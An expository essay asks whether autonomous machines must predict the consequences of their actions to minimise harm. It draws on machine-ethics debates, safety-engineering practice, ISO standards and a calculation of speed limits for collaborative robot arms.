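# Must a machine represent the consequences of its actions to minimise harm?

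## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophers and engineers, studies how machines that act without direct human control, such as care robots, driverless trains and some software, ought to behave, and how to build machines that behave that way. Most other work on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence concerns the developers and operators who can do harm through poor design or misuse. The field is small. When Winfield, Michael and colleagues surveyed it in *Machine Ethics* in the late 2010s, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all of them in laboratories.

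In *Moral Machines* (2009), one of the field's founding books, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that people can trust a multipurpose machine that works out of its owner's reach and responds flexibly to its surroundings only if they can be confident that its behaviour satisfies appropriate norms. They hold that this goes beyond ordinary product safety. They write that an autonomous system can minimise harm only if it is "cognisant" of the harm its actions could cause and uses this "knowledge" to choose among them. Wallach and Allen put both words in quotation marks and concede that they may apply to machines only as metaphors.

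Critics answer that engineers already prevent harm with guards, limits and emergency stops in machines that have no awareness. The disagreement matters in practice because cognisance is hard to build. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot would have to perceive that a person is at risk, and from what, and that the risk changes if the person is frail or a nurse is standing by.

### What the claim commits its authors to

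Allen, Wallach and Smit made the claim earlier, in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), without the concession about metaphor. They wrote that to minimise harm, a system must be cognisant of possible harmful consequences and act accordingly. They noted that nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, though its designers may be at fault, and that a complex automaton that causes harm in ignorance may be just as blameless. But they thought such blamelessness gives too little protection to the people who could get hurt.

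The later appeal to metaphor seems consistent with the earlier position. In 2006 the three had already set aside the question of whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent, and they said they disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer has a mind. They described the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. So the claim is about a function the machine performs, and someone who thinks no machine knows anything can still accept it.

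Wallach and Allen claim that cognisance of consequences is necessary for minimising harm, not that it is sufficient. A machine that reliably takes the least harmful action without representing consequences would therefore be a counterexample, but one that represents consequences and injures people anyway would not. The condition has two parts, since the machine must have information about consequences and must use it in choosing what to do. A car that logs a crash forecast and drives on regardless meets only the first.

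Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as representing a consequence. On a generous reading, any device whose behaviour fits its surroundings counts, which makes the claim nearly trivial because almost every working device qualifies. A strict reading requires a component that works out what would follow from each action before the machine acts, and many ordinary safety devices then become possible counterexamples. Wallach seems to lean towards the strict reading in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009). He allows that designers can anticipate every situation in simple applications and program the right response, but holds that a machine likely to meet unforeseen circumstances needs some method of explicitly evaluating courses of action.

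### Three forms of representation

Design time is the period before a system operates, and run time is the period while it operates. A system's policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what it observes to what it does. These terms let us distinguish three things that "representing consequences" might mean.

An *explicit consequence model* is a component that a system queries at run time to predict the consequences of each action it could take. Its core is a world model, which predicts how the environment changes after each action. *The Computer After Me* (2014) phrases the query as "what if I carry out action x?", which the system repeats for several possible next actions before choosing among them. Winfield, Blum and Liu gave a laboratory robot such a component in *Towards an ethical robot*. A car's satellite navigation is an everyday example. It predicts the travel time of each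 route and recommends the quickest, although the consequence at issue is a late arrival rather than an injury.

*Stored consequence values* are limits, rules or scores that somebody worked out from predicted outcomes at design time and the system only looks up or applies at run time. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a cash machine that caps daily withdrawals. The bank chose the cap by considering how much a thief could take with a stolen card, and the machine only checks withdrawals against it. Stored values are quick to apply and easy to check, but they depend on the assumptions of whoever set them. Moor also describes a program that records years by their last two digits, which compares dates correctly until the end of 1999 but then places 2000 before 1999.

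An *implicit model* is information about consequences that an observer can recover from a system's behaviour, though nobody built a component to hold it. The dial on an old wall thermostat stores a target temperature, but no part of the device stores the fact that heating warms a room. Someone who watched the thermostat for a week could work that fact out, assuming the device does its job, because it turns the boiler on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as radioactive sites, uses the thermostat as its example of a device that reacts without making a decision.

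People often explain machines in terms of beliefs, which makes it easy to claim too much for implicit models. Moor gives the example of a word processor that corrects a spelling because it "believes" that another is right. He calls this way of explaining machines the intentional stance, a term he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and notes that one can adopt it because it is useful without supposing that the computer believes anything. A machine therefore has an implicit model only if an observer could extract the information from it.

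A machine's behaviour also doesn't always show which form it uses. The same white paper describes an imagined robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't clean the floor because the noise would wake someone asleep in the house. A cleaner with a world model could decide this by comparing the outcomes of cleaning now and cleaning tomorrow. A cleaner with a timer that keeps it off from ten at night until seven in the morning would behave the same way on most nights. But if a nurse were sleeping in the afternoon after a night shift, only the cleaner with the model would stay off, provided it also had a sensor that could detect her.

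### Four possible holders

A representation of consequences can also be located outside the machine. The designer may have it, in her head or in a written risk assessment, and build a machine that contains none of her reasoning. It may be part of a computation run during design, as when engineers simulate thousands of braking manoeuvres to find a maximum speed, then ship the machine with that limit but without the simulation. It may be in the acting system, as it is in the navigation device, or in a separate monitor that watches the acting system and can overrule it.

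The white paper recommends monitors for software that is hard to analyse. A simpler, more analysable "governor" should stand between a machine-learning component and the motors, possibly on its own hardware so that one fault cannot disable both. Such a monitor may only check a stored limit, such as a safe speed. It may also use a formal description of the system to predict whether the system is about to break a stated requirement, and intervene before it does. Engineers call this predictive runtime verification.

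The word "it" in Wallach and Allen's sentence is ambiguous when a machine includes a monitor. Suppose that a learned controller proposes actions and a monitor blocks the dangerous ones. The machine as a whole arguably selects its actions in light of their consequences, but the controller does not. Anyone judging such a machine therefore has to say which component they mean.

### How safety engineers prevent harm

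Safety engineering is the practice of identifying hazards, removing or limiting them, and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the basic vocabulary for machinery. Its *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The standard leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment. Discussions of machine ethics use "harm" more widely, for any injury or loss to someone, and in that sense the cash machine's limit prevents harm too.

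Hazard analysis starts from the limits of the machine, meaning what people will use it for, the space it moves in and how long it will last. Engineers then list the hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. If the risk is too high, they change something and repeat the analysis. ISO's draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (2025), extends the listing of hazards to artificial intelligence whose behaviour evolves by itself.

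ISO ranks the available measures. If a garden shredder's blades could take off a finger, the engineers' best option is to design the hazard out, with an inlet so long and narrow that no hand can reach the blades. If they cannot do that, they guard against the hazard, for example with a cover. A warning on the casing and in the manual comes last. This order reflects experience. ISO (2003) explained in an earlier edition that features of the machine itself tend to remain effective, whereas even a good guard may fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions.

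A shredder's cover normally has an interlock. It prevents the blades from starting until the cover is closed, and signals them to stop if someone opens the cover while they are turning. The interlock is a *safety function*, a part of a system whose only job is to prevent or limit a named harm. Standing still is the shredder's *safe state*, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue safely. Some machines cannot reach a safe state as easily, such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop.

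Engineers present the results of this work in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This evidence can be hard to provide for newer systems. For example, image classifiers sometimes give different answers for two pictures that look identical to a person, so the white paper recommends that a safety case for a machine with a neural-network classifier include evidence about this problem.

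### Acceptable risk and least harm

The word "acceptably" marks a difference between what safety engineers usually aim at and what Wallach and Allen ask for. In the draft standard, ISO defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, with legal requirements as the minimum. If $R(d)$ is the risk that remains in a design $d$, and $R_{\max}$ is the tolerable level, the engineer's test is

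$$R(d) \le R_{\max}.$$

To minimise harm is to compare actions with one another. Let $A(s)$ be the set of actions available in a situation $s$, and $H$ the harm that results. The system should take the action

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \mathbb{E}[H \mid s, a],$$

which is the action with the lowest expected harm, once each possible harm has been weighted by its probability.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard by two routes, one with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody and the other with a one-in-ten-million chance. If the tolerable level is one in a hundred thousand, both routes pass, and a robot that takes the riskier one is acceptably safe but doesn't minimise harm. If the robot instead loses its brakes on a slope with people in every direction, no action passes, so the threshold can't guide its choice, but a ranking of the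 actions still can.

In practice the gap is smaller than it is in the formulas. ISO adds in a note that risk is usually tolerable once further feasible measures would not reduce it significantly, which pushes designers some way towards a minimum. But they reduce risk for the design as a whole, not for each action in each situation. Minimising also needs a restriction, because a car that minimised harm above all else would never drive. A workable version compares only actions that still serve the machine's purpose, and includes stopping when the others are harmful enough. People also dispute whether $H$ covers every injury that follows an action or only the amount by which someone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

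The formula for $a^*$ does not specify who finds the minimum or when. A machine could calculate it at every step, or engineers could calculate it beforehand for every situation they can list and store the answers in a table. The machine would then minimise harm by looking up the answers, as long as it met only situations listed in the table. Such a machine fits Wallach and Allen's claim if the table counts as "knowledge", but is a counterexample if only run-time prediction counts.

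### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Philosophers often sort machines by a scale that Moor proposed in 2006 and restated in 2009:

- *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into their design. Moor's examples include the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of nearby ground.
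- *Explicit ethical agents* process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* make such judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor uses "implicit" in a different sense from the one in "implicit model". His cash machine is an implicit ethical agent, yet its limit is a stored value that any technician can read. His scale also doesn't measure whether a machine predicts consequences. A navigation device predicts them but has no ethics in it. Conversely, Winfield and colleagues describe a robot by Bringsjord and others that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to meet an attack with violence. It uses a logic of forbidden, permitted and obligatory actions, which arguably makes it an explicit ethical agent, but such a logic need not include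 a forecast of who gets hurt. We can therefore use Moor's categories to describe machines, but not to settle whether Wallach and Allen are right.

### What to ask of each case

Anyone who offers a machine as evidence in this dispute needs to establish which harm was at stake and who was at risk. They also need to show whether the designer, a computation run at design time, the acting system or a separate monitor represented the consequences, as well as when and in what form. Finally, they need to show how the people nearby were affected.

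The shredder's engineers foresaw the harm, a cut hand, at design time and recorded it in their risk assessment. The interlock stores a single rule, to stop the blades when the cover is open, and predicts nothing. If a scarf goes down the inlet while the cover is shut, the interlock does nothing.

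## Why some say safety features are not enough, and the reply

The shredder's interlock is useless against the scarf because its designers made no provision for one. They could add a sensor that detects a jammed inlet, but there would still be accidents that they had not thought of. Machine ethicists generalise from cases like this to defend Wallach and Allen's claim. Pieced together from several authors, the reasoning has five steps:

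1. Designers cannot list in advance every situation that an autonomous machine will meet.
2. The action that does least harm differs from one situation to another.
3. So the machine has to choose its action at run time.
4. A choice that reliably favours the less harmful action has to use information about outcomes.
5. So the machine has to represent the consequences of its actions.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are inferences from them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise or show that one of the inferences fails.

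### What designers want and what they specify

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, support the premise that designers cannot list every situation. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from, and they trace this gap to three causes. The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely at design time. The system is also complex, and may change as it learns. Finally, the system takes over decisions that used to depend on a person's interpretation and ethical judgement, which nobody had needed to write down.

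City driving has all of these problems. Road users vary widely in size and speed, and people will probably behave differently once automated cars are common. Human drivers also break rules when it makes sense to. If something blocks the lane, most will cross a solid centre line to get round it, and an automated car that doesn't may surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision.

Burton and colleagues argue that letting a car learn from examples, instead of writing rules for it, only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the car has learned the intended behaviour. They describe a classifier that gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although a person could hardly tell the two frames apart.

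Predicting outcomes doesn't close the gap either. Burton and colleagues' second case is AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The developers translated "cure the patient" into taking actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient towards states with better scores, and Burton and colleagues say the gap arises in that translation. For example, some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the program might recommend more fluid even when a doctor could see that the patient already had too much. The premise therefore causes trouble for machines that use predicted consequences as well as for those that follow fixed rules, because somebody has to specify which consequences count and what the machine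 can observe.

Engineers narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. They limit automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, or to city districts they have mapped in detail, and they may have the car stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous. None of this requires the car to represent harm. But each restriction makes the car less useful, and Burton and colleagues expect engineers to relax the limits as they gather evidence.

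### Scheutz's stronger claim

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Scheutz goes further than Wallach and Allen. He predicts that autonomous robots will hurt people despite the standard precautions, and argues that the only way to minimise this harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations "in human-like ways". Such robots would need explicit representations of norms, duties and values as well as information about consequences.

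In one of his hypothetical examples, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts moving, and the frightened cat sprains an ankle jumping off. In another, a warehouse delivery robot stops abruptly because a worker has come close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The warehouse case is good evidence that the least harmful action varies, because the robot causes the injury by stopping, which is normally the safe thing for a machine on the ground to do.

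Scheutz then asks how a designer might repair a robot that follows the rule "in situation $S$, do $A$" when $A$ is wrong in $S$. The designer could add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check. The robot might then do nothing, which can also be harmful, so the designer forbids inaction where necessary and has the robot take the best remaining action. If every action is forbidden, the robot has no permitted action to choose. It could fall back on the action with the highest utility, a numerical score for how well an action serves the robot's goals, but this won't help unless the score reflects harm to people. The designer therefore needs a score that accounts for the situations that may follow from each action, which gives the robot something close to an explicit consequence model.

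Scheutz doesn't think safety features are enough. A robot may have no estimate of the harm, and getting one may be dangerous. He imagines a military transport carrying wounded people that detours into enemy territory to see whether it could rescue some missing soldiers, putting its passengers at risk. Calculating the harm may also take too long in an emergency. He accepts that designers can work out strategies beforehand for limited domains, but doesn't think they can for "open worlds" where new situations keep arising.

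He thinks weighing costs and benefits is the wrong method altogether for moral dilemmas. In one example, a patient wakes in severe pain and asks a care robot for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down. The medication would be harmless, so the consequences are easy to forecast and favour giving it. The case is difficult because the robot has a duty to ask first. The example suggests that acting well takes more than knowing about consequences, but what it takes to minimise harm is a separate question.

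Scheutz doesn't establish that moral competence is the only way to minimise harm. He concedes that researchers don't yet know what human moral competence consists of, so it is hard to say whether it would prevent more injuries than better sensors. A pressure switch that kept the vacuum cleaner from starting with a weight on top would have protected the cat. He is more convincing when he argues that a robot can't learn from hurting someone if it doesn't register the harm. Manufacturers can learn from accidents and change the design, but they do so slowly, and only when somebody reports the accident.

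### Guards, sensors and restricted places

The best-known reply to such arguments is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without live input from a person, and whose reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security. They quote Scheutz's claim and answer that many technologies can hurt people. Manufacturers and users have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the product. For example, a lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on anyone, a lawn mower has a guard over its blades, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries.

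The lift door also shows a weakness in the inference from step 1 to step 3. Its designers never listed everything that might come between the doors, such as an arm, a walking stick or a dog on a lead. They didn't have to, because one sensor can detect many kinds of obstruction and reopening the doors is the right response to nearly all of them. Designers can therefore provide for situations they never listed, as long as those situations call for the same action.

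When a machine is too complex for its designers to predict, van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend restricting the context in which it operates. AlphaGo's designers may have no idea which move it will make next, but this endangers nobody because the program only plays the board game Go.

This proposal is closer to Scheutz's position than it looks. In his preprint, he says that moral competence is the only way to minimise harm "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots", which he considers unrealistic. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins omit that exception when they quote him. Restricting where robots may operate is a partial prohibition, so both sides can agree that it would prevent harm. They disagree about how far society can or will restrict robots.

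Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people could knock over a frail resident. Its trainers make sure it is reasonably safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. The program has no moral role, even though lives depend on the call.

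The dog is a good example against the need for moral reasoning but a weaker one against the need for information about consequences, because a trained dog has learned from the results of its earlier behaviour. A dog's handler is also usually close enough to intervene, whereas Wallach and Allen were writing about machines that work beyond their owners' reach.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that if any potential for harm called for moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, every connected phone, fridge and kettle would have to be a moral agent, which they regard as absurd. They also accuse machine ethicists of reducing ethics to safety. Ethics covers rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life, and merely avoiding injury to people addresses none of these. They argue that if developers aim to prevent harm, they should call their products safe robots. They propose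 a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to moral reasoning in machines, however, and Wallach and Allen's condition requires less than that. A car that predicts a collision and brakes isn't weighing rights or values. Its predictor supplies exactly the information that Wallach and Allen ask for, yet van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call it a safety feature. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about moral agents and still hold that some machines have to predict harm.

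### Replies from machine ethicists

Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) reply individually to van Wynsberghe and Robbins in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, and they disagree with each other about a good deal. Alejandro Rosas accepts that designers can make many machines safe without giving them moral reasoning. He thinks robots will need it only when they can learn about any domain of facts and move around freely.

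Others object that preventing harm is not the only aim. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson imagine a robot minding a young child who is about to run in front of a speeding car. The robot might rightly push him over, which hurts him a little. The example also concerns harm, because a safety function that prevented all forceful contact would expose the child to a much worse injury. Fabio Fossa describes a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose care robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. He agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that ethics is more than safety, but concludes that a machine that handles such cases well should therefore not be called a "safe robot". Ben Byford worries that a robot with only built-in safety features will do nothing in situations its code doesn't cover.

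Adam Poulsen proposes combining safety features with ethical decision-making. His autonomous wheelchair has proximity sensors that force it to stop when something is near. It can also decide to let an impatient user control the steering and speed, for the sake of the user's independence. If the user is about to hit someone, the safety layer locks the controls and the chair returns to autonomous mode. Poulsen would not give a surgical robot the same freedom, because an ethical decision during an operation might injure the patient.

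He argues that a robot that respects its user's values might reduce psychological harm, and ultimately physical harm. His evidence is indirect. A study with 102 participants found such a care robot acceptable and usable, which does not show that it prevents harm.

Alan Winfield rejects complexity as a special reason for building moral machines because, he argues, every robot behaves somewhat unpredictably in an unpredictable world. Yet he is convinced that ethical behaviour requires an agent to predict the consequences of its own and others' actions. He therefore accepts a conclusion about ethical behaviour much like step 5, without relying on the usual argument from unforeseen situations.

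Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that the choice between safe machines and moral machines is a false one. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But they identify three kinds of case in which safety may not be enough:

- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone has fallen into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

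In each case they add the condition that handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

These cases don't all bear equally on minimising harm. Some failures to rescue can be fixed just by adding another safety function. A sprinkler system, for example, uses a heat-sensitive valve to prevent harm from a fire it didn't start. The patient who refuses medicine raises a question about respecting her choice, which concerns harm only if overriding her counts as harming her.

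Weighing one person's safety against another's is the most relevant case. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when it can no longer avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They think engineers could probably build a crude version already. Such a car would compare the outcomes of its possible actions, if only by the number of people at risk.

Burton and colleagues think that dilemmas of this kind mislead designers. Designers aim to keep cars out of them through cautious driving, and where a collision is unavoidable the car can try to reduce the kinetic energy of the impact. This energy is proportional to the square of the speed,

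$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,$$

so halving the speed at impact cuts it to a quarter, whoever is in the way. A car that simply brakes as hard as it can will usually reduce injuries without estimating any. The rule gives no guidance, though, when braking isn't enough and the car could still steer towards either of two people. Formosa and Ryan accept that safer cars will make such cases rarer, but not that they will disappear. Neither paper gives figures for how often they occur, so it remains unclear how much harm depends on handling them well.

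Formosa and Ryan also consider a later version of the proposal to restrict contexts, which Robbins calls "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid robot at a sink might. The equivalent for cars would be zones with special signs and markings, and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that cars could still break down in front of one another, and people could still wander in. If automated cars turned out to be safer than human drivers, keeping them inside such zones could also increase harm overall, even while making the automated cars safer, because everyone else would still be exposed to the more dangerous drivers.

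### The "safety plus" objection

Some critics say that the laboratory robots researchers call ethical merely extend the range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would be a more accurate name. Winfield and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which you stop a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a large hole in the pavement. Your act keeps her safe, but it is also morally good, because you anticipated the consequences of her inattention and acted out of care for her. They argue that an act is ethical because of the intention behind it. Robots have no intentions, but an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers.

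This reply is too broad, because it also covers a lawn mower with a guard. The person who added the guard also meant well, and the guard embodies that intention just as the robot embodies its designers' intentions. If designers' intentions are enough, the mower is an ethical machine, and Winfield and colleagues lose the distinction they wanted to draw.

Anticipation is a better place to draw the line. The robot in their account predicts that someone is about to come to harm and acts on the prediction, which no mower guard does. A moral philosopher they consulted suggested that, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, a robot that responds to consequences can attend to one kind of moral consideration, whether or not it can choose the right action all things considered. Whether we call this ethics or "safety plus" makes no difference to minimising harm.

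### What Yampolskiy means by safety engineering

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also argues for safety engineering and against machine ethics. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he challenges researchers to develop intelligent systems that can prove they are safe, even if they repeatedly improve themselves, which is quite different from fitting guards and interlocks.

Yampolskiy and Fox expand the proposal in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They consider machines of roughly human ability or above, which could design their own successors. They say a rule or a constraint on behaviour cannot be the safety mechanism for these machines, since a machine cleverer than its designers could probably get round it. The machine must have safe and stable goals from the beginning. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof, which outsiders could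 check, that it and any upgrade are safe.

They reject constraints like interlocks for such machines. An interlock works on a shredder because the shredder cannot look for ways to run its blades with the cover open. The evidence for safety also differs, since engineers test an interlock and estimate how often it will fail, whereas a mathematical proof would cover every behaviour that the formal description of the system allows, including untested behaviour. But the proof is only as good as the description, so the semantic gap returns, because the formal definition of "safe" may not capture what people meant.

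Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge serious obstacles. Large systems contain many errors, and a single bug or hardware fault could undo the guarantee. There is also a difficulty in logic. Let $T$ be a formal system of the usual kind, strong enough to express facts about its own proofs, and let $\Box P$ mean that $T$ proves the statement $P$. Löb's theorem says that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

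In words, if $T$ can prove "if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$ is true", it can already prove $P$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this for every $P$, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones. A machine that reasons in $T$ and has to approve a successor that reasons in the same way would need a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. By the theorem, it cannot derive that assurance within $T$. Yampolskiy and Fox say that this may make the proofs they want impossible.

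In a later interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy described safety engineering in more familiar terms, as product design judged by whether a system strictly follows its formal specification. A military drone that finds possible targets but leaves the decision to fire to a person fits this model. Muehlhauser objected that such constraints would not be enough for fully autonomous machines, and Yampolskiy agreed. He thinks such machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them.

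Yampolskiy's views therefore give doubtful support to critics who think that guards are enough. He objects to machines that pass moral judgement on people, especially about who lives or dies. But he and Fox propose machines that would pursue what humans value, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that in unfamiliar circumstances without predicting the results of its actions.

### Doing what is best without calculating it

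Moral philosophers draw a distinction that is missing from step 4, the premise that a choice which reliably favours the less harmful action has to use information about outcomes. A *criterion of right action* states what makes an action right, while a *decision procedure* is a method that an agent uses to decide what to do. R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971 to defend utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Critics had complained that nobody can calculate the consequences of every action, and he answered that the theory could be correct about what makes actions right without being a method for choosing them. In 1984, Peter Railton argued that someone who cares about the best outcome may do better by not always aiming at it.

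A nurse who washes her hands before seeing each patient probably prevents more infections than a colleague who stops each time to estimate whether washing is worth the trouble, because the estimates take time and tiredness will bias them. Her habit does well by the standard of fewest infections, even though she doesn't use that standard to decide whether to wash.

The formula for the least harmful action is a criterion, and a machine meets it whenever its policy produces that action. The machine may calculate the action, look it up or react without doing either, as a spring-loaded valve does.

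To minimise harm, a machine must observe some difference between any two situations that have no least harmful action in common, because a fixed policy gives the same response to the same observation. The machine therefore needs information about the situation it is in, but it doesn't follow that it needs information about what its actions will lead to.

Rosas describes a machine of this kind in his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. A care robot could follow rules of the form "if the facts are $p$, do $x$", which its programmers derived from ethical principles that are not in the program. He writes, "The robot does not use such principles, only the programmers do." His point is about principles, but it applies equally to forecasts of harm.

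These rules can become unmanageable. If a situation has $n$ relevant yes-or-no features, a complete table may need $2^n$ entries, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Designers avoid this by writing rules that ignore most of the features, as the lift door's rule does, or by training a system on examples and relying on it to generalise. Either way, they risk leaving out a difference that matters.

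Still, a policy that reliably avoids harm doesn't come about by chance. Either somebody knew that closing doors on an arm would injure it, or a training process rewarded actions with better outcomes. A person or a process has to use information about outcomes at some point, so a weaker form of the fourth step holds. But this weaker form doesn't show that the machine must represent consequences when it acts. The third step is similarly ambiguous. A lift "chooses" at run time in the sense that its sensor reading determines whether the doors reopen, but it doesn't compute what would happen if they closed.

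The comparison with people favours Wallach and Allen in one respect. Railton's agent doesn't always aim at the best outcome, but would change her way of life if she came to think it indefensible. Likewise, the nurse can notice that a new soap is giving patients rashes and stop using it. A lift cannot notice that its doors have started to hurt people, so an inspector or the manufacturer has to. Leaving revision to people works well for machines that change little and stay where people can inspect them, but less well for a machine that is far from its designers and meets new situations faster than they can respond.

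Calculating consequences at run time does not guarantee a better result either. The military transport and AI Clinician examples suggest that a crude rule may do less harm than a resource-intensive forecast or a prediction from a poor model.

### Which machines the argument applies to

The argument fails at the second step for lift doors and lawn mowers, because the least harmful action hardly varies. Dishwashers and cash machines operate in settings narrow enough for designers to work out suitable responses in advance, as Scheutz allows. The warehouse robot is a harder case, because stopping suddenly can injure someone. But engineers could make the robot slow down earlier or rearrange the warehouse to keep workers out of its lanes, and neither change would require the robot to predict a collision.

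The first three steps are most convincing for cars in city traffic and care robots in homes, which share unpredictable places with people. No single action is safe everywhere, since a car that stops may be hit from behind and a care robot that stops may leave someone on the floor. In an emergency there may be no time to ask a person. Such a machine has to respond differently to situations that nobody listed, so its designers have to give it some way of doing that.

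Engineers could give a machine a model that predicts consequences, or they could rely on stored or learned rules that happen to generalise well. The five-step argument doesn't show that the rules must fail, although some mathematical results suggest that any agent able to handle enough different tasks will contain a model of its surroundings anyway. Engineers who rely on rules have to produce evidence that the rules still give acceptable actions in unlisted situations, and those who rely on predictions need the same kind of evidence about the predictions.

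## Industrial robots beside people: limits calculated before the robot runs

Factory robot arms are a good test of whether stored rules can prevent harm, because they are strong enough to injure people and their safety rules are unusually explicit. For a long time the main rule was to keep people away while the arm was running. But barriers can create hazards too. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes an experienced die-casting operator who died in 1984 after a hydraulic robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

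Keeping people out also prevents a person and a robot from working at the same bench. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for such shared work, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. The standard covers two methods that let an arm keep moving near people. *Power and force limiting* allows only gentle contact, while *speed and separation monitoring* stops the arm before anyone can touch it.

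### From possible contacts to pain limits

The company that installs the robot, called the integrator, first lists the ways the robot's arm could touch someone. Sirris, a Belgian research centre, advises integrators to include intended contacts, accidental ones and those caused by equipment failure. Integrators then sort the contacts into two types. In a *transient contact*, the body part can recoil, as when the robot bumps a worker's forearm. In a *quasi-static contact*, the robot can clamp the body part against something, such as a hand against the bench.

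Next, the integrator looks up how much force and pressure each body part can take. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits in ISO/TS 15066 largely to an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally starts before injury, so these limits are cautious. Because the experiment tested slow pressure rather than blows, the specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face, forehead and skull.

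In 2016 ISO expected the values to change in later editions, but the 2025 standard repeats them unchanged. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested more than 100 people with a swinging pendulum and with slow pressure, and calculated limits for both types of contact.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can limit speed more easily than it can limit the force of a future collision, so engineers convert one into the other. They treat the arm as a mass $m_R$, the body part as a mass $m_H$, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. When the arm hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. If the arm approached at relative speed $v$, the energy that has gone into the spring is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where

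$$\mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ as the permitted force, gives the maximum speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, apply the formula to the back of the hand. The specification gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a permitted force of 280 newtons for the first half-second, then 140. Their robot is a UR10e, an arm that can carry 12.5 kg and whose moving parts weigh about 30 kg. The specification lets engineers take half the moving mass plus the load as $m_R$, which is 15 kg for an empty gripper. If the hand cannot recoil, $m_H$ is in effect infinite and $\mu$ equals $m_R$, so

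$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{15 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 0.26 \text{ m/s}.$$

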